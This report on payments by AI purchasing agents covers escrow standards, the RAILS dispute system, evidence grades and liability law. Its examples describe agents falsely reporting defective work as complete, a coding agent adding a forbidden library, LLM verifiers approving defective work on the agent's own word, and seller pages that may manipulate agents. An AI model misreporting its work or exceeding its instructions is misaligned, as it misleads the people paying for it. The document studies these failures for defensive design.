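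An evaluator can also stall by never giving a verdict. Sun and colleagues found that if this happens, neither ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard for escrowed jobs, nor Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP) gives an honest worker another way to get its work accepted within a fixed time. Automatic payment after a deadline would protect the worker, but it would also pay for bad work if the evaluator were merely offline. An automatic refund would let a buyer get free work by colluding with the evaluator.

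### The PACT draft

*PACT* (Sharma, 2026), an individual submission to the IETF from September, combines escrow, bonds and deadlines in one signed contract. A service called the facilitator holds the price, the seller's bond and a fund for verification separately. Unlike an x402 facilitator, it could therefore steal the money, although its signed records would be evidence of the theft.

By default, a contract goes through these states:

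1. **Proposed:** The manufacturer and the checking company sign the terms, including a hash of the test that the result must pass.
2. **Funded:** The facilitator holds the price, the bond and the verification fund. If the company misses its deadline, the contract becomes "abandoned" and the manufacturer gets its money back.
3. **Delivered:** The company submits the result with the required evidence, and an independent verifier runs the agreed test.
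4. **Releasing:** The result has passed, and the company receives the price. The challenge window opens, and the facilitator keeps the bond.
5. **Final:** The window has closed, any subcontracts are final, and the bond goes back to the company.

If the result fails, the contract becomes "disputed". The facilitator first returns any unreleased money to the buyer. It then reimburses a successful challenger's costs from the verification fund, compensates the buyer from the bond, and pays the challenger a reward from the rest of the bond.

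PACT's formula for the bond is stricter than the one above because the facilitator does not know what the work costs the company. It assumes that the cost could be as high as the price:

*B* ≥ *w* · (1 − *p*) / *p* + *E*

*E* is the amount released before the verdict. For the compatibility check, with a detection rate of 10% and nothing released early, PACT requires a bond of $900 instead of just over $200. In the draft's own example, a seller deposits $18 on a contract worth $180. This bond deters cheating only if the buyer can catch at least 91% of false results, so the example requires checking every delivery.

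If the verifier checks every delivery, the formula allows a bond of zero. But the seller will already have been paid if a later challenge shows that the verifier was wrong. In the example, the buyer could then recover only $18 of its $180.

Sharma does not accept relying on open challenges alone to detect false results, since nobody is obliged to check. The draft recommends a cheap test agreed on by both sides rather than a complete rerun. If a test cost $0.30 instead of $30, a $100 reward would make checking worthwhile once 0.3% of results were false. If only a sample of results is tested, the selection depends on both the delivery and a random value that the buyer committed to beforehand, so neither side can choose which results to test.

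To deter bribery, PACT lets the buyer challenge its own seller and gives every independent challenger the full reward, so a cheater would have to bribe each of them. However, a $200 bond covers only two rewards of $100, and one challenger could pretend to be several.

The draft also has no rule for a verifier that never records a verdict, so the price could stay in escrow indefinitely. It does penalize a seller that misses the deadline, but if a contract guarantees only the return of money already released, a seller that delivers nothing keeps its whole bond, because the escrow has released nothing.

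Sharma has published software that checks PACT's message format and calculations, but knows of no services that exchange such messages. The draft expires in March 2027 unless someone renews it.

### ERC-8004's validation registry

An escrow contract must also specify whose verdict it accepts. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, defines public registries for agents' identities, feedback about them and validations of their work. A validator could record in the validation registry that it had rerun the compatibility check, and an escrow contract could require that entry before releasing payment.

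The registry does not ensure that an entry belongs to the right job. Sun and colleagues submitted eight entries with different links to the task, the output or the payment, and the registry accepted all of them. An escrow contract that requires only a positive entry might therefore pay for the check of model B because a validator approved the check of model A. The contract itself has to compare the task, the output and the payment, and accept entries only from a chosen set of validators.

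Adoption is still limited. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites research showing that many registered agents are placeholders and that only a small group has detailed evidence of past work. Payments can also be hard to connect to a registered agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that all jobs under Virtuals' ACP go through one shared escrow contract, which usually pays the provider at a different address from the one in the provider's ERC-8004 entry. Someone who looked up the checking agent's registered address might therefore not find the $100 payment.

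## How a dispute is decided

An escrow contract can pay out on a verdict, but somebody has to reach it first. When the manufacturer finds 40 model B sensors in the box, it wants its $1,840 back, and the seller may answer that it shipped what the agent ordered. Software can check the signatures in milliseconds, but deciding who bears the loss also requires knowing what the parties agreed, what caused the mistake and which rules apply.

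### Six questions about one box of sensors

A dispute about an agent's purchase combines six separate questions, as de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan argue in *RAILS* (2026):

| Question | What signed evidence can show | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization: was the agent allowed to place this order? | The limits the manufacturer signed | What the limits mean if they say only "sensors" |
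| Execution: what actually happened? | The order, the payment and the seller's acknowledgment | Whether to believe the person who opened the box |
| Performance: did the purchase fulfill the task? | Whether the model numbers match | Whether a similar sensor would have been good enough |
| Attribution: who caused the failure? | Where model A turned into model B, if the records are complete | Who should have prevented it |
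| Loss: what did it cost? | The $1,840 | The cost of machines standing idle |
| Settlement: who pays whom? | The terms the parties signed in advance | How the contract, network rules or law apply |

The cause of the mistake matters more than what was delivered. If the agent ordered model A, the seller broke the contract. If the agent ordered model B against its instructions, the seller did nothing wrong and the payment was valid, but the manufacturer still has useless sensors. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan argue that existing dispute systems don't cover the second kind of failure because they deal only with seller misconduct.

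### How RAILS reaches a decision

RAILS, short for Real-Time Agent Integrity & Ledger Settlement, is a proposed system for answering the six questions before a payment becomes final. Both authors work for Evolutionairy AI, which develops RAILS and has a commercial interest in assessing merchants, as de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues disclose in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). The sensor purchase would go through five steps:

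1. **Obligation:** The manufacturer and the agent provider sign a contract that software can read. It describes the task and the test for success, which is that the delivered sensors are model A. It also sets the evidence required, the minimum grade of that evidence, who will judge it and what happens to the money in each case.
2. **Evidence:** The agent provider and outsiders such as the carrier submit their records. The package includes the digest of the obligation, so nobody can reuse it for another purchase.
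3. **Verification:** Several verifiers, which can be simple programs, language models or people, examine the package independently. Each gives a verdict and a confidence level, and lists the evidence it relied on.
4. **Decision:** A program combines the verdicts and records whether the agent completed the task, whether it followed the rules, who was at fault and how large the loss was.
5. **Settlement:** The program signs an instruction to release, refund or hold the money.

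RAILS has six grades of evidence:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | A plain statement by the agent | "Ordered 40 sensors as requested" |
| SIGN | A statement signed by the agent | The agent's signed order |
| WIT | A statement signed by an outside witness | An inspector's report that the box contains model B |
| REC | A signed receipt from an outside system with no stake in the result | The carrier's delivery scan |
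| ATT | An attestation from trusted hardware | An attested log of the compatibility check |
| PROOF | A cryptographic proof | A proof of inference for the compatibility check |

The grades rise from SELF to PROOF, except that neither WIT nor REC ranks above the other. A witness saw something happen, while a receipt records that a system processed something, and according to the paper, there is no general reason to prefer one.

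By default, a verifier's vote has this weight:

*weight*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ if all the evidence it relied on reaches the minimum grade, otherwise 0

*W*ᵢ reflects the verifier's record in earlier cases. In the paper's main example, a coding agent is hired for $1,500 to fix a bug but adds a software library that the contract forbids. The agent's report claims "no breaking changes", and a language model acting as a verifier accepts this. The verifier discloses that it relied on the report, which is only SELF, so its vote does not count. Another verifier finds the library in the attested code, and RAILS releases $1,300 and withholds $200 to cover removing the library.

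A second example resembles the sensor purchase. A user asks an agent for a 100-watt laptop charger costing at most $60, and the agent buys a 65-watt version for $45. The card network's credential is valid, and the merchant ships what the agent ordered. One verifier passes the purchase because the merchant shipped the unit, but another fails it because a third party's product data lists 65 watts. RAILS decides that the agent failed.

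That verdict is sensible, but the voting rule does not produce it. The default is a weighted majority, and one vote on each side is a tie unless the verifiers have different weights. In the coding example, too, one verifier objected to the library while two others found no violation of the rules they checked. RAILS would need another rule that fails the task if any single requirement is unmet. The paper leaves whoever runs the system to decide how to handle conflicts.

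The decision is provisional until the evidence meets the minimum grade, the combined confidence is high enough, the verifiers have no unresolved conflict and the appeal window has closed. Until then, the payment system must be able to reverse the payment. The paper assumes that x402 allows this, but an ordinary x402 payment is practically irreversible, so the money would have to wait in escrow.

### A guarantee about the grade, not the verdict

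The central claim of RAILS is a soundness property:

Emit(*S*) ⇒ cls(*B*) ⪰ φ

The system issues a payment instruction *S* only if the evidence *B* behind it has at least the minimum grade φ. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that the proof of this property follows directly from the definitions, because the rules forbid instructions based on weaker evidence. The property also depends on the evidence being graded correctly, verifiers being honest about what they relied on, and the parties having signed the minimum they intended.

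Even if all three hold, the verdict can be wrong. Suppose the minimum is REC, and a verifier sees the carrier's genuine delivery scan and concludes that the manufacturer received its sensors. The scan shows that a parcel arrived, but not which model was in it. If it was the wrong model, the seller still gets paid and the soundness property still holds. A proof that the compatibility check ran correctly would have the highest grade, but it wouldn't show which model was in the parcel either.

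The minimum grade can exclude even the best evidence. An inspector's signed report that the box contains model B has the grade WIT, which does not meet a minimum of REC, so a verifier that relied on the report would have no vote. RAILS permits the parties to add grades, so they could avoid this by adding one above SIGN but below both WIT and REC and making it the minimum.

Combining evidence can also inflate its grade. RAILS gives the combined evidence the lowest grade that is at least as high as every item's grade. A witness statement and a receipt together would count as ATT, although no trusted hardware was involved. The formula alone would allow a payment on this basis, but RAILS prevents it by first testing each verifier's evidence separately.

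Grading is also complicated. In the charger example, the merchant's own shipping receipt is graded REC, although the merchant has a stake in the sale. In the company's later study of merchants, an offer signed by a merchant gets only SIGN.

RAILS compares the purchase with the signed obligation, not with what the manufacturer wanted. If the agent had drafted the obligation and written "model B" into it, the wrong sensors would pass. The paper states this limit.

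### What the tests of RAILS measured

The evaluation used 180 invented cases in which an agent claimed to have finished a job. Nine language models judged the claims, first alone and then as verifiers within RAILS. When the only evidence for defective work was the agent's own report, the models alone approved between 0% and 96.7% of it, with Mistral Large approving 86.7%. Within RAILS, none of this work passed with any of the nine models.

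RAILS achieved this by refusing to decide, not by finding the defects. In 30 matched cases, true and false reports had the same wording, and no model approved the true reports more often than the false ones. The four models that approved no defective work also approved at most half of the legitimate work. An agent's own report should therefore not release money, however convincing it sounds to a language model.

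With a strict minimum for evidence, RAILS can miss defects. In some cases, only an informal, unsigned note revealed the defect. RAILS declared these cases unverifiable, while Claude Opus 4.8 caught all but one of the defects by reading the notes. In the sensor dispute, RAILS might similarly exclude an unsigned email from a warehouse worker saying that only model B was in stock.

In a simulation of jobs worth $1 to $100,000, no jobs passed when the minimum was fixed at ATT. Lowering the minimum for small jobs let 40.7% of jobs through, while 99.9% of the money still required ATT or better. Both figures are consistent with a threshold of roughly $100, given how the simulation distributed the amounts. The sensor order would be far above that threshold, so it would require ATT or better, but trusted hardware can only attest to a computation and can't confirm what is in a box.

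The paper also reports no violations of the soundness property in about 1.23 million simulated attacks. These runs confirm that the program follows its specification. Catching verifiers that lied about their evidence took a median of 547 audit rounds at an audit rate of 2% and 46 rounds at 40%. Tests on real purchases have not yet been done.

### What a settlement system needs from the evidence

Whoever decides the dispute, cryptographic evidence is useful only if it meets six requirements:

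| Requirement | What could go wrong in the sensor dispute |
|---|---|
| A third party can check it | Only the agent provider's own software can verify the log |
| Someone can still open the committed data | The bank has the order's digest, but everyone who held the order has deleted it |
| The time is fixed | The agent provider writes a suitable "plan" after the sensors arrive |
| The signer maps to someone liable | The signature is valid, but nobody can connect the key to a company |
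| The set of records is complete | The log omits the change to model B |
| A rule says what missing evidence means | The seller produces no packing record, and nobody knows whether it therefore loses |

AP2's dispute checks help with the first requirement but do not specify how long the parties must keep the order. Completeness usually requires a second record that the first party does not control.

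Connecting a key to a liable company is partly an administrative task. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can allocate responsibility for agents' payments, but that practical ways to prove delegated authority and supply reliable evidence in disputes are missing. GLEIF has an interest in this conclusion, but the need is real, because the seller has nobody to sue if the purchasing agent's key leads only to a software account.

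Rules on missing evidence often decide who wins. If an agent submits no evidence by the deadline, RAILS treats this as a failure to perform. If the evidence is too weak, RAILS closes the case as unverifiable and issues no payment instruction. The money then stays where it is, which favors a seller that has already been paid. Money in escrow could be stuck unless the contract has a further rule.

US federal courts are more cautious about drawing conclusions from lost data. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may presume that lost electronic information was unfavorable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive the other side of it. The rule applies when that party should have preserved the data and nobody can restore or replace it. A seller that negligently deleted its packing records would not automatically lose, but the court could take milder measures.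 The parties can agree on a stricter rule in their contract.

A matching hash can make it easier to bring a digital record into court. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14), a qualified person can certify that a copy is authentic, typically by comparing its hash with the original's. The other side can still dispute whether the original's contents were true.

### Does a valid signature make a mistaken purchase authorized?

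An agent's signature does not create authority. But if the manufacturer gave the agent authority to buy sensors and the agent chose the wrong ones, most rules will treat the payment as authorized. The manufacturer's chances then depend on the forum and on who made the mistake:

| Forum | The agent ordered A, and the seller shipped B | The agent ordered B by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| US contract law | The buyer can generally reject the goods | The contract is generally binding, with exceptions for some mistakes |
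| Card-network dispute | The buyer can claim that the goods were not as described | The goods match the order, so this claim fails |
| US consumer credit card law | The charge can be a billing error | The charge is probably authorized |
| Regulation E, for US consumers' bank accounts and debit cards | A complaint about the goods is not a covered error | The transfer is probably authorized |

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every US state except New York has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract that binds their principals even if nobody reviewed the agents' actions or the terms. Under its official comments, such programs are tools, and the user of a tool is generally responsible for the results.

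UETA lets people avoid the effect of some errors they make while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error. This does not help the manufacturer, whose own agent made the mistake. A more useful provision applies when both sides have agreed on a security procedure for detecting changes or errors and only one follows it. That side can avoid the effect of a change the procedure would have caught. Suppose the manufacturer and the seller have agreed to compare digests, and faulty software changes model A to model B in transit. If only the seller skipped the comparison, the manufacturer could avoid the altered order.

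Other cases fall under the general law of mistake. A buyer can sometimes cancel a contract because of its own mistake if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A signed mandate could therefore help the buyer even when the agent ordered model B, because a seller that received an open mandate naming model A had reason to know the order was wrong. Evidence that the seller's product page manipulated the agent could also help, by showing that the seller caused the mistake.

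Under card network procedures, the buyer complains to its bank, the seller's bank can contest the claim with evidence, and the network decides if the banks cannot agree. Visa's rules include a category for goods that do not match their description. The buyer usually has 120 days and must first try to resolve the problem with the seller and return the goods. The seller's signed checkout would be strong evidence for whichever side it supports.

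De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that some card-network rules, including Visa's from April 2026, now address agent purchases. Common technical standards are less advanced. EMVCo, which the major card networks jointly own, published a framework for agent payments in September 2026, but Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes it as a basis for discussion, not a final set of rules.

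Regulation E protects US consumers against unauthorized transfers from their bank accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorized if another person initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. This definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or login details, unless the consumer has told the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorized. According to the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given.

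These rules work against a shopper whose agent bought a shirt it was only supposed to find. The bank could argue that the shopper gave the agent provider access to the account. The shopper could reply that a program is not a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization. But if the program is just the shopper's tool, then the shopper initiated the payment, and it still isn't unauthorized.

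The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief obtained the card or login details by fraud. A seller that manipulates an agent through a product description never obtains those details, so it is unclear whether this protection applies. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, also sees possible gaps in how the laws on electronic transfers and consumer credit treat payments by agents, but it does not call for immediate regulation.

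The manufacturer cannot rely on Regulation E, because it covers only accounts for personal, family or household use. For wires and similar transfers from business accounts, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code can make a payment binding even if the customer did not authorize it, as long as the bank and the customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. If that procedure is to check the agent's signature, a valid signature can therefore bind the manufacturer to a payment it did not authorize. The manufacturer may still recover the money if it can prove that an outsider placed the order without getting the key or other access through the manufacturer.

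### What an agent's signature means in the EU

Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, courts cannot reject an electronic signature as evidence merely because it is electronic. A "qualified" signature, which requires a certified device and an approved provider, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. An AI agent cannot be the signatory, because the regulation reserves that role for natural persons. A company can use an electronic seal instead, and a qualified seal creates a legal presumption that the data is intact and came from that company.

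An ordinary Ed25519 signature from the purchasing agent would be admissible but would not create these presumptions, so the manufacturer would have to prove, for example, whose key it was. Under the regulation, a qualified timestamp also creates a presumption that its date and time are correct, and a 2024 amendment added one about the order of records in a qualified electronic ledger. None of these presumptions covers whether model B was the right sensor.

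Under EU payment law, if a customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank's record that a card or other payment instrument was used is not necessarily enough to prove authorization. The customer may still lose the dispute if other evidence shows that they had let the agent pay.

### Who should pay for an agent's mistake?

Banks generally place the loss on the customer. Wells Fargo has told its customers that they are responsible for how their agents behave with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others have warned that customers may have to pay if they authorized an agent that then misunderstood them, as KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports. The banks argue that they can check whether a customer gave an agent access, but not what the customer told it to buy.

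American Express promised more in April 2026, when it announced that it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by agent errors. The agent would have to be registered and send American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent. In November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described this protection as already available, but American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes it as a future benefit and lists the specification for registering agents as unfinished.

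Merchants can argue that they delivered what the agent ordered. If a payment is reversed, they may lose the sale and the time spent on the dispute, and frequent disputes may raise their processing fees. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan therefore expect merchants to welcome checks before payment. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve existing card protections. Neither arrangement clearly covers an agent that followed its instructions but bought the wrong thing.

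Some officials focus instead on the responsibility of companies that provide agents or accounts. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who give agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

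Wagman, who runs an AI company, suggests deciding liability in advance, for example by assigning it to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The card industry similarly made businesses that had not adopted chip cards liable for certain counterfeit fraud. Under such a rule, the agent provider would pay if its model confused A with B, and the manufacturer would pay if it had asked only for "sensors". Applying the rule would require evidence of the original instruction, not just of the order.

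### What sellers' websites leave as evidence

A dispute can also depend on what the agent read before it ordered. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested whether agents could access merchants' websites, whether the published terms were precise enough to decide on a purchase, and what evidence of those terms would remain.

The detailed test covered an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service. Each was assigned a shopping task with seven criteria, such as the total price, the cancellation terms and the exact product. A criterion was determinate if the merchant's pages settled it, even if the answer was unfavorable. None of the four websites settled all seven. The resort listed a nightly rate without saying how much tax would be added. The airline promised cancellation without penalty on one page but stated on another that part of the fare was nonrefundable.

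Missing taxes would matter in the sensor purchase too. The $1,840 price is $160 below the limit, so an agent that sees only the price cannot tell whether it is allowed to buy. Tax and shipping totaling more than 8.7% of the price would put the order over the limit.

The same problem appeared in a larger test of 330 online merchants, where fixed rules could determine the total price at only 18. Tax was the obstacle at 137 others, and shipping at 41. These figures probably make the websites look worse than they are. When an AI model reviewed 192 of the rules' verdicts on prices and other terms, it agreed with only 62%, and most of the rules' errors involved terms the website had in fact stated.

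Some agents cannot read the terms at all. Two test programs that identified themselves as automated both failed to read the home page at 105 of 555 websites (18.9%), including 29.2% of retail sites. The researchers did not send disguised requests for comparison, so it is unclear whether the sites blocked the programs for identifying themselves.

In the detailed test, the only evidence of the terms before purchase was the agent's own record, which has the lowest RAILS grade. A hash of the saved page would not prove that the seller had displayed it. The study stopped before checkout, so it did not measure what evidence a completed purchase would add. It also tested only four merchants in detail, and the AI assistant that rated them had helped write the criteria.

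Better evidence could come from several parties, each of which can confirm something different:

| Source | What it can confirm |
|---|---|
| An offer signed by the merchant | The merchant committed itself to these terms |
| A copy saved by an independent witness | The merchant displayed these terms at this time |
| The payment processor's record | The amount, the payee, the time and the status of the payment |
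| The carrier's scan | The delivery and its time |

AP2's signed checkout belongs in the first row. If the promise that the sensors fit the manufacturer's controllers had appeared on the product page but not in the checkout, the manufacturer would still need a witness to prove it.
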